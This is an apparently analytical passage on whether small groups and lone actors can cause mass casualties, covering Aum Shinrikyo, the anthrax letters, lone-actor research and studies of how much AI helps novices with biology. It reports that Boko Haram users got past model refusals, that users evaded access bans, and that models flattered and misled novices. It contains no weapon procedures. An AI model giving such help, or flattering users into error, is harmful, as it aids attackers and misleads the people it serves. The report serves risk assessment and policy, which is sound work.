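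Aum could keep trying only because the police did not stop it. Sakamoto, the murdered lawyer, had represented more than 20 former members in claims against the cult. After he and his family vanished in 1989, an Aum badge was found in their home, but the police treated them as missing for years. In 1993, neighbours of an Aum building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell, which came from one of the failed biological attacks. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

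*Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review on Nippon.com, summarises the account of the police investigation in a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, who headed the National Police Agency's criminal affairs bureau at the time of the attacks. After the Matsumoto attack, local police focused on an innocent resident. By August 1994 they knew that a judge hearing a case about Aum was among the victims, and that a company linked to the cult had bought suspicious chemicals. On 16 November, 124 days before the subway attack, the agency's laboratory found traces of sarin in soil from near an Aum site.

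Most of the delay had ordinary bureaucratic causes. Senior officers feared that a raid would get their men killed, and they needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency. Only three prefectural forces had jurisdiction. The National Police Agency wanted elite detectives from Tokyo, who could not take part because Aum had committed no known crime in the capital. That changed in February 1995, when members kidnapped a man there and caused his death, and the police set a raid for 22 March. The plan was an open secret. The Yomiuri newspaper had put the soil finding on its front page on New Year's Day, a magazine reported on 16 March that the police were preparing a major raid, and six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo police. The cult attacked on 20 March, two days before the planned raid.

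"We were completely behind," Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025). The journalist David Kaplan, who co-wrote a book about the cult, told Schreiber that the authorities had failed "at almost every turn".

The little police pressure Aum faced did disrupt its weapons work. In autumn 1990 officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The officers did not know that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on the land, but its leaders assumed a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. CNAS describes the police pursuit as "remarkably lax" but says that occasional police action led Aum to shelve the work several times. In 1995, however, the expectation of a raid prompted an attack, because by then the cult had a weapon it could use. It seems fair to infer, though from only one case, that pressure is safest and most useful early, and that a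 slow, well-advertised investigation of an armed group is the worst choice.

Bleek recommends something like "broken windows" policing, in which the authorities respond firmly to a group's smaller crimes before it commits larger ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why COVID probably hasn't helped bioterrorists, despite fears* (2022) advises security agencies to prioritise groups with apocalyptic beliefs and to notice when they recruit specialists. It also mentions RISE, a small Chicago group that collected bacteria in the 1970s in the hope of wiping out humanity and repopulating the Earth. The police arrested its two leaders before they hurt anyone.

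Strange beliefs are common and almost always harmless. Danzig compared the danger from cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty. A police force that watched every sect would waste most of its effort and violate religious freedom. But police could have properly investigated Aum's murders, kidnappings and fraud without considering its beliefs. Japan has since banned the production and possession of sarin, and its police have set up specialist units for chemical attacks, so a group that behaved as Aum did would probably not last as long today.

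### What AI could have supplied

Aum's failures are more than 30 years old, and the techniques have become easier since then. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the cost and expertise needed for biological weapons have been falling for nearly a century. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a new tool usually brings new problems, which only a user who already understands the work can solve. Libya and Iraq both acquired centrifuges for enriching uranium, and inspectors later found the machines still in their crates because nobody knew how to use them. She said in an interview that people had made similar predictions about gene editing ten years earlier, and that scientists were still learning how it works. Her argument is a good reason to expect delay but a weaker reason to expect the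 barriers to stay as high as they are, and she does not rule out that AI could one day contribute to a biological weapon.

Some of Aum's obstacles may have been shortages of information. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) divides tacit knowledge into types. Some is physical skill, such as a steady hand, which an AI assistant can do little to provide. Some is merely unwritten, because people could put it into words but rarely do. Some is communal, meaning it is spread among specialists in different fields. Sandbrink expects AI to help with the unwritten and communal kinds, and thinks such help might have allowed Aum's Seiichi Endo to complete one step at which he failed.

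The sapphire story supports this division. The secret about skin oil was easy to state once somebody thought to, and an assistant that had absorbed enough laboratory gossip might have passed it on. It would probably have been less help with the year of practice that followed. Transformer's 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes a test of laboratory troubleshooting designed to probe hands-on knowledge. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it in 2025. Much of what experts call tacit knowledge can evidently be written down. But the same article reports a laboratory trial in which AI gave novices little significant help.

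| Obstacle | Aum's case | Could better information have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the wrong field | A virologist led work on bacteria | Yes, for anything that another specialist could have explained |
| Unwritten know-how | The cult had no experienced mentor | Partly |
| Practical skill | Members had little relevant practice | Hardly |
| Haste | Leaders moved on before solving problems | No |
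| Poor self-criticism | Leaders ignored bad results and flattered Asahara | No, because they already had the results |
| Fear of the police | The cult dismantled its facilities in 1990 | No |

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that groups like Aum could achieve far more devastating results with AI guiding them step by step. That is plausible for the problems in the first two rows of the table, but the paper does not address those in the last three, which did at least as much damage to Aum's programme. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) accepts that AI seems to be lowering the knowledge barrier, but says that knowledge has rarely been the only limit, and that the effect on actual attacks depends on whether the material and organisational barriers also fall.

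AI might weaken some of the organisational barriers too. With a capable assistant, a secretive leader who picks loyal people over competent ones loses less by it. He would also need fewer specialists, so fewer people could defect or talk to the police. An assistant might have told Asahara the truth, since it had no position in the cult to protect, though chatbots also tend to flatter their users. Transformer reports that when Google tested Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, the models sped up experts' research but misled novices, partly by telling them what they wanted to hear. Later models may well do better. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about trained people than about novices. Endo, a trained scientist working just outside his own field, is close to the kind of person they had in mind.

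## Whether lone actors who want mass casualties can cause them

A lone actor has none of the money, buildings or recruits that Aum Shinrikyo had. The case for not worrying much about such people has four steps:

1. An attack that kills a very large number of people takes rare skill.
2. People with that skill almost never want to use it this way.
3. People who do want to kill on that scale lack the skill, or the patience to acquire it.
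4. Successful attempts by lone actors are therefore extremely rare.

The record since 1990 is consistent with the conclusion but too short to establish it, so the argument depends on how reliable its premises are. All of them have exceptions, which matter more here than in ordinary crime because a single exception with a destructive enough weapon would be a catastrophe.

### Dozens of deaths and thousands of deaths

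A lone actor can cause mass casualties if the term means dozens of deaths. Omar Mateen killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub with semi-automatic weapons, and he needed no rare skill to do it. CTC Sentinel describes his attack as the deadliest act of terrorism in the United States since 2001. The premise that causing mass casualties takes rare skill is plausible only for attacks that kill many hundreds or thousands of people.

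Mateen's case still supports the wider argument, since he killed about ten times as many people as the anthrax letters did, without the expertise needed to make them. Few lone attackers kill nearly as many people. RAN (2021), the European Union's network of practitioners who work against radicalisation, cites a study of 120 European lone-actor cases between 2000 and 2014, in which only one in four plots and one in three attacks killed anyone.

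Nobody knows how many people have the skill to carry out the worst attacks. Olvera consulted two experts, whose estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes ranged from under a hundred to tens of thousands.

### Bruce Ivins

Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's medical research institute for infectious diseases, is the best-known exception to the premise that skilled people don't want to kill. In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax to two senators and several media organisations. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), five people died and 17 fell ill. Another ten thousand took antibiotics as a precaution, and one contaminated mail centre stayed closed for more than three years.

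The investigation took seven years and over 600,000 working hours. Investigators considered more than 1,000 possible suspects, and in 2002 the public learned that they were interested in another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom genetic evidence later cleared. In 2007, tests developed for the case traced the spores to a batch that Ivins had created and maintained. The department concluded that Ivins had posted the letters alone. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court heard the case. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that a National Research Council committee reviewed the laboratory work and found that it could not by itself settle where the anthrax came from. The department also had other evidence, including Ivins's unusual laboratory hours just before each mailing.

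If the department was right, at least one highly skilled person was willing to kill with a biological weapon. It's less clear that he wanted mass casualties. The department thought one motive was that his life's work seemed bound to fail unless something unexpected happened, which suggests that he wanted alarm more than deaths. The first letters even told readers to take penicillin, although later ones said "You die now".

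Ivins does seem to have contemplated a mass shooting in 2008. *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011) reports that a panel of psychiatric experts, which a federal judge had asked to review his records, concluded that only his involuntary commitment for treatment had prevented it. That fits the idea that even experts turn to simple weapons, though by then he was under investigation and may have had no real chance to use anything else.

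The panel also found that his decades of mental problems should have kept him from getting a security clearance or working with dangerous pathogens. People like Ivins are therefore rare in laboratories partly because of screening, though it failed in his case. Screening has to rely on what people do and say, because there is no type of person to look for. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that no member of the panel believed a bioterrorist profile exists. HSToday reports that an FBI study of lone offenders, all men aged 15 to 88, found no meaningful demographic profile either.

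By Olvera's count, the anthrax letters are the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. The attacker was an insider with the relevant expertise, so the rarity of such people is less reassuring than the many failures by amateurs.

### Skill and patience among violent people

Bergen and Pandey's finding that many attackers had studied engineering also holds in a larger and more varied group. For their book *Engineers of Jihad*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog examined the education of 335 militants, including jihadis, right-wing extremists and leftists. CTC Sentinel reports that engineering was by far the most popular subject among those who had been to university. This counts against the assumption that people who want to kill are mostly incapable of technical work. It doesn't by itself prove that engineers are unusually prone to violence, because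 engineering is a common degree in many countries.

Researchers disagree about how well educated lone actors are. Smith, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States*, studied federal cases covering 264 completed or prevented incidents since 1980 and found lone actors significantly better educated than members of groups. Hamm and Spaaij (2015), in *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America*, studied 98 cases since 1940 and found lone actors less educated and more prone to mental illness. The two studies used different cases and periods, and both included so few people that a handful of graduates could change the result.

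The evidence on patience is somewhat better. Righetti estimated how long people who had started work on a biological attack would keep at it. He used past terrorist plots, most of them involving guns and explosives, and a survey of biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. As a check, he looked at how long ordinary people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. His rule of thumb is that the number still trying halves each time the required effort doubles. By this rule, about 16% of those willing to spend a month would spend six months, and 8% would spend a year. The survey gave lower figures of about 15% and 5%.

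Most would-be attackers would therefore give up, as the reassuring argument claims, but the few who persist pose most of the risk. Among science graduates without a doctorate, the survey's median answers imply that those who would keep trying for at least a year account for 63% of expected successes in the laboratory.

### How lone actors come to notice

Many lone actors reveal something of their intentions before they attack. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, coded the behaviour of 55 lone actors before their attacks and concluded that most were neither very lethal nor very secretive. Righetti, citing their work, reports that 26% disclosed specific intentions about the attack. Hamm and Spaaij's figure of 76% is much higher because it covers looser kinds of disclosure. According to Quartz's *Lone-wolf terrorists often reveal their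 plans well before an attack*, it is the share of American lone attackers since September 2001 who publicly revealed their plans in the weeks and hours beforehand.

Other researchers found warning signs. RUSI (2016), a London defence think tank, drew on a database of 120 European lone actors and judged them "not as invisible as is sometimes assumed". CNA (2025), an American research organisation, found that 61.5% of the domestic terrorists in its database had been in contact with police, mental health workers, teachers or similar professionals before the attack. Not everyone in that database acted alone.

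Smith and colleagues, however, found that lone actors stayed free for an average of more than 1,900 days, or over five years, between their first preparatory act and their arrest, compared with 370 days for members of groups. The lone-actor average is easy to misread as planning time, or as a sign that the police are very bad at catching people who work alone. Lone actors took no longer to plan than groups did. They were only about 6% of the terrorists in the data, and if that share applies to the 314 people charged, roughly 19 lone actors were responsible for 65 incidents, or more than three each. The five years therefore include the time that repeat offenders spent at large between attacks, and a few very long careers could have raised the average considerably.

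Lone actors are still harder to catch than groups because they do less that police could notice. Smith and colleagues recorded 2.49 preparatory acts per incident for lone actors and 8.42 for groups, which also hold meetings that informers can infiltrate. If police had a 10% chance of noticing each act, they would miss all of a lone actor's preparations about 77% of the time (0.9^2.49) and all of a group's about 41% of the time (0.9^8.42). Part of the gap in recorded acts may arise because investigators can record only the acts they discover. Lone actors would also lose some of their advantage if they attempted a more ambitious weapon, which takes far more preparation than a shooting.

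Many lone attackers can leak their intentions and still remain free for a long time, because someone has to hear the threat, take it seriously and report it. Much of the leakage in Hamm and Spaaij's cases also came only shortly before the attack.

### Why a skilled and patient attacker may be different

These figures come mainly from attackers who used guns and bombs. There are several reasons to doubt that they apply to the rare attacker with real expertise and patience.

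Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Re-examining the lone actor terrorist* attributes leakage to amateurism, inexperience and a desire for recognition, and adds that impatience makes some attackers easier to catch. A patient, experienced scientist would have fewer of these weaknesses, but might still want recognition. *Radicalization patterns and modes of attack planning and preparation among lone-actor terrorists*, by Lindekilde, O'Connor and Schuurman, compares 33 cases and finds signs that attackers who radicalize in different ways also differ in how they plan and how secretive they are. Averages across all lone actors can therefore be a poor guide to any one type.

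Motive may also affect what attackers reveal beforehand. *What Can We Learn From the Similarities and Differences* (2017), a study funded by the National Institute of Justice, found that lone terrorists and mass murderers without a cause behaved much alike before their crimes but differed in how they leaked their intentions, with the terrorists broadcasting theirs. Someone with a private grievance, as Ivins seems to have had, may not think of an audience until after the attack.

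People capable of the difficult laboratory work in a plot are probably better than average at the rest of it. Several reviewers of Righetti's report pointed this out, so he raised his estimate of such people's success. The databases also leave out anyone who prepared quietly and was never identified.

Ivins is a mixed case. He was careful enough to escape the investigators for years while working among the people who were helping them. Yet he also had a long psychiatric history, wrote emails about his deteriorating mental state, and promised in 2008 to go out in a "blaze of glory". People who saw warning signs before the attacks either did not understand them or did not act.

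### The apocalyptic residual

The reassuring argument treats skill as the main barrier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asked what would happen if that barrier disappeared. He imagined that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard discovered an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion, using only glass, metal and a battery. (In reality a bomb needs fissile material, which is very hard to produce.)

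In Bostrom's story, Szilard first tries to keep the discovery secret. He can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. A government ban on physics research also fails, because dismissed students work out what the ban is for and scientists abroad make the same discovery. After the first cities burn, governments try to confiscate the materials, but glass and metal are everywhere. People abandon the cities, and governments resort to harsh searches and constant surveillance. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies collapse into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

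A few people acting separately could destroy the cities in this story. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them, so punishment cannot deter them. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people.

Whether the few people who want mass casualties could devastate civilisation depends on how easy the weapon is to make and how destructive it is. Bostrom compares two weapons that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If it is a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to be destroyed within a few years, because one team would be enough to do it.

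Bostrom also argues that reducing the number of such people would lower the risk surprisingly little. Nobody knows whether a new technology would require one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation. If the number required is equally likely to fall within any power of ten, the chance that R attackers are enough is proportional to the logarithm of R. Going from 8,000 to 4,000 then lowers the risk by only about 8%, within Bostrom's estimate of 5–10% for halving their number. Even a hundredfold reduction would only about halve the risk.

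That reasoning assumes a technology that an average person can use. The result is different when few people have the skill. The table shows how likely it is that anyone has both the wish to cause mass casualties and the ability, using Bostrom's figure of one in a million and assuming that the two are unrelated.

| Share of people able to do it | Expected number both willing and able | Chance of at least one | Chance if half as many were willing |
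|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| One in 1,000 | 8 | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.8 | 55% | 33% |
| One in 100,000 | 0.08 | 8% | 4% |

Halving the number of willing people roughly halves the risk in the bottom row but barely changes it in the top two. The reassuring argument therefore holds when few enough people have the ability, but a modest increase in their number can make it fail.

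### Is the wish rarer than Bostrom assumes?

Bostrom infers "one in a million" from the diversity of human character, not from a survey or count, and cites motives that range from ideological hatred to delusion and curiosity. He acknowledges in a note that far fewer people would use nuclear weapons than engage in malicious hacking. Righetti puts the US homicide rate at five to eight per 100,000 people a year, which is at least fifty times one in a million. But most killers target a particular victim, which is very different from wanting to destroy a city. Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed thought the wish to start an epidemic was exceptionally rare, though several thought an attempt once in a generation was plausible.

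People who choose such an attack may not stay this rare, either. Bostrom expects more people to choose one once an attack has succeeded and everyone knows it can be done. That seems likely, since mass shooters and drivers who ram crowds have imitated one another.

A second objection is that people who want to cause mass casualties tend to lack the ability. Delusions and rage make long, careful work harder. The scientists best placed to do harm have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice, and employers try to screen out the unstable. Aum's leaders had a similar problem as a group, because their beliefs made them bad at checking their own work. If the wish to cause mass casualties were ten times rarer among capable people than in the general population, the next row down in the table would apply.

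No one has measured this relationship for the most destructive weapons. Ivins and the militant engineers are evidence against a negative relationship. Righetti assumes in his model that biology PhDs are ten times as likely as other science graduates to try to make a virus, but this is his judgement about which method would occur to them, not evidence that biologists are more murderous. It seems reasonable to believe that the relationship is negative for people who want to kill millions, but there is no good basis for saying how strong it is. Even a tenfold effect would not protect the world described in the table's top row.

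The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more harm. In "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend, whether for guns, poison, germs or hacking. He also warns against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely scenarios. The recent fall in CBRN attacks is consistent with his view, but it is not strong evidence, because Bostrom describes a sudden change after a particular discovery, and years of steady figures could precede one. Bostrom leaves open whether such a discovery exists.

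They disagree less about what to do while the skill is scarce. Bostrom notes that a dangerous technology may at first require specialised equipment and training, and that closer vetting of laboratory staff could make a real difference while it does. The panel on Ivins recommended tighter screening for the same reason. Vetting works only on people who need a job in a laboratory, so it becomes less useful as the skill spreads to other people.

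## How much AI adds to a small actor's abilities

Vetting laboratory staff protects the public only while few other people have the same skills, so it matters whether AI is spreading them. Until 2026, most public studies tested what people could plan or look up with AI's help, and the few hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. Larger experiments and accounts from the field have since shown more clearly how much AI helps novices, but how much it helps trained scientists is still poorly understood.

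### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the trial as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial measured how much they could teach rather than how often they would refuse.

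*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which participants worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Together, the tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks.

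Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person doesn't show that AI made anyone worse, and most of the smaller measures favoured the AI group. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. On one of those four tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

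Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.6). They chose that analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result, which could itself easily have missed a real effect. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 (17%), about two and a half times the internet group's rate, for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that those models did not have a dramatic effect, but only weak evidence against a doubling.

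The 5–7% success rates also don't measure a novice's odds of making a weapon at home. The participants had a stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find, pay for and hide. But they had only eight weeks, could ask no other person for help, and had less reason to persist than someone determined to kill. Twenty-five left early or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as failures.

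Some participants may have used the AI badly. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial who also wrote the GovAI report, discusses the trial in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. He notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. More practice might therefore have improved their results. But the evidence for this is thin, because on the one task with enough successes to check, heavier users of AI did not do significantly better than lighter ones.

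The models also often recommended the wrong materials on one task, so although the AI group placed its first orders sooner, it was no more likely to order the right things. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, the AI group came to think AI was less useful, while the other group grew more convinced that it would have helped.

### What forecasters had expected

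Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives the median forecast of how many novices would finish the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
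| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster thought AI would more than double the success rate. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, and they overestimated even what people could do with a search engine. They may have forgotten how hard the work was when they first learned it. But the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for trusting generalists over specialists.

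Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again after telling them the results, and most either lowered their estimates of epidemic risk a little or left them unchanged. The forecasters now expected 7% of an AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. They may have overcorrected after their earlier forecasts proved too high. Parry and colleagues point out that AI's scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

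### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, gave a very different impression. The researchers recruited 57 novices, of whom 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. The novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.6 to 6.9).

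Expert scores were available for four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have lowered their scores. Models working alone often did better than novices using the same models, so experiments with inexperienced users can understate what a model can contribute.

Participants in the study knew whether they had AI, and a few found questions from two of the public tests posted online. The researchers stopped collecting data early on the more exposed test and asked participants not to look up answers. These flaws could change the exact multiple, but they probably don't account for a fourfold difference.

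### Why both results can be true

A fourfold improvement on computer-based tasks would bring a fourfold improvement in the laboratory only if lack of information were what stopped people. As a made-up example, suppose that 80% of novices with the internet work out what to do, and that one in twelve of those has the dexterity, patience and luck to finish. The success rate would be 6.7%. An assistant that told every novice exactly what to do would raise it to 8.3%, an improvement of only a quarter.

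AI's advantage also depends on how much time a person has. Someone with a few hours to answer a question gains a lot from AI because learning from the internet is slower. Over eight weeks, someone using only the internet can catch up. This would explain why the AI group in Active Site's study progressed faster on some steps but did not finish more often. It also fits the view that written advice can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge but not practised manual skill.

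Testing by the British government has produced similar results for written work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write workable plans for a demanding piece of virology with AI as with the internet alone. The finding appears in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests that began in November 2023. The institute also says its internal studies show that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. Their success doesn't by itself show that AI helped, since five people at Active Site succeeded without it, so the size of the effect the institute measured matters more than whether some novices succeeded.

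### Newer models and trained users

Both experiments used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the frontier. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to METR. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but the trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year and using cheaper written tests for the models in between. He adds that this schedule makes sense only when a company can tighten safeguards after release, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

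The main argument against being reassured by the Active Site trial is that AI has become more capable since. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed human experts on a test of longer tasks that combine biology with software. In one check, an OpenAI model wrote a procedure that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. A robot can do some of the handwork that the novices in the trial failed at, but a small actor would still need access to one, and its owner can control who uses it.

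Companies' own tests of newer models also show larger gains. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic set 33 biologists with doctorates a planning exercise about a catastrophic scenario. Those with the model averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. Even the best plans were not fully workable, and nobody tried to carry one out. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, states that tests of the company's 2025 models clearly showed they could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, and that it can no longer give this assurance for its newest models. The company therefore no longer has a simple reason to dismiss the risk, though losing this assurance is not the same as finding a large uplift.

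Higher test scores since the Active Site trial do not show that the gap between a model's knowledge and a novice's results has closed. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten most expert virologists at troubleshooting before the trial began, yet the people with AI finished no more often than those without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. A repeat with the best models of late 2026 would probably find a larger effect than the first trial did, because those models make fewer mistakes and depend less on skilful questioning, but nobody knows how much larger.

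Trials with experts are even more badly needed. Bruce Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo's Seiichi Endo were both trained scientists, and a trial of novices can't measure how much a model would help someone like them. Righetti says trials with experts are harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

### How armed groups use AI

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members of both main factions told her that their faction had set up specialist units that put commanders' questions to AI models and passed the answers back. Former members of the faction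 aligned with the Islamic State described training sessions that foreign jihadists ran between 2023 and 2025, one of them attended by 30 to 50 leaders and fighters.

The groups used ordinary products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, for help with weapons, planning and reviews of past attacks. The former members said AI had helped them make more powerful explosives and taught them to fight in smaller, better coordinated units. They said the models sometimes refused, but trained users could get past the refusals. Some of them were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but the weapons and tactics they described were all conventional.

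Juelich's study is strong evidence that an armed group will organise itself around AI if it thinks AI is useful. It contradicts the common belief that jihadists use AI slowly and mostly for propaganda. It is much weaker evidence that AI increases an attacker's abilities. HSToday notes that the study neither measures the gain nor claims that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The interviewees could not know how their attacks would have gone without AI. Foreign operatives trained them to use it, so some of the improvement may have come from those operatives' experience of war. Boko Haram also has far more resources than most small actors, and one former fighter described sending 200 men on a single operation.

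In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works against terrorist use of the internet, published *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, which reports a test of 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. About a third of the responses contained usable help beyond what a web search easily finds, and 57% were full refusals. Two open models with their safeguards removed complied with almost every request. The organisation has also recorded over 30 publicly known cases in which extremists or mass attackers used AI as a practical aid, which it links to more than 70 deaths.

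The test measures only whether help is available, because nobody tried to act on the answers. The organisation also decided for itself what counted as usable. The death toll doesn't show how much AI contributed either, because an attacker who consulted a chatbot might have killed just as many people without one. Even so, a third is a high proportion, especially for single questions with no follow-up.

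### Five biology cases

Anthropic's threat report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Three concerned viruses, and the other two mainly venoms and toxins. All involved people who had evaded the company's ban on users in certain countries. In the first case, the company's biological filter blocked the requests it was built to catch. In the second, it kept a researcher on Anthropic's weakest models for weeks, which the company judges gave mostly clerical help. In the third, a customer used the far stronger Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The filter did little to impede the last two, because it aims to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and this research was on new compounds that might also become medicines.

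Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. For *Anthropic report* (2026), the physician Céline Gounder consulted Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. He told her that all the pathogens in question cause disease naturally somewhere in the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement doesn't prove much either, since the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. Researchers who hide their identity might be working on a secret weapon, or they might just want the best tools available for their careers. Koblentz said it was impossible to tell from the cases whether any of the work was connected to a state weapons programme.

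The cases also provide little evidence about terrorists. The users were working scientists, some of them with state funding, and none is known to have belonged to a small group planning an attack. Anthropic selected the examples and withheld names, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation. A wider search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

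The cases do illustrate how hard it is to recognise a dangerous user from the text of a request. A scientist who wants to weaken a virus for a vaccine may ask much the same questions as one who wants to strengthen it. Anthropic concludes that filters alone can't separate the two, and that the safe way to offer its models' strongest biological abilities is through programmes for users it has checked. Gounder adds that no US law required the company to build its filter or to publish what it found.

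### The case for scepticism

Sceptics argue that all this reflects how AI companies and researchers think more than how terrorists do. Terrorists have been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, from newspapers to television to social media, but to kill people they have mostly used what is cheap, reliable and close to hand. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 CSIS brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, explains this as a sensible response to danger, because a failed experiment can kill its maker or expose a whole network to the police. Guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80% of attacks over the past decade, and a group that already has them has little reason to spend scarce money on something new.

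Much of what a chatbot offers was already available. For years before chatbots existed, terrorists could study a target from a laptop using maps, photographs and public documents. Byman and Subrahmanian mention the man accused of leading a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. Indian investigators say he learned about explosive devices from YouTube and ChatGPT, but it isn't clear from the court papers what ChatGPT added to the videos. Chatbots can also invent things, which is a serious drawback when a mistake may be fatal, and a conversation with one leaves a record that could reach the police.

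Planning is only part of an attack. Many plots collapse because the attackers panic, lack experience or get basic arrangements wrong, and better advice does little to prevent panic. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, with an overall effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They think AI will matter more for propaganda, recruitment and fraud.

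Sceptics also argue from history. In 2009 President Obama warned that a terrorist attack might one day come from a few keystrokes on a computer. By mid-2026 no destructive cyberattack had been confidently attributed to a terrorist organisation, though criminals and states now use AI heavily in hacking. Over the same period, terrorists killed people with knives and vehicles. They argue that money and attention governments devote to an imagined catastrophe are not available for preventing attacks like these.

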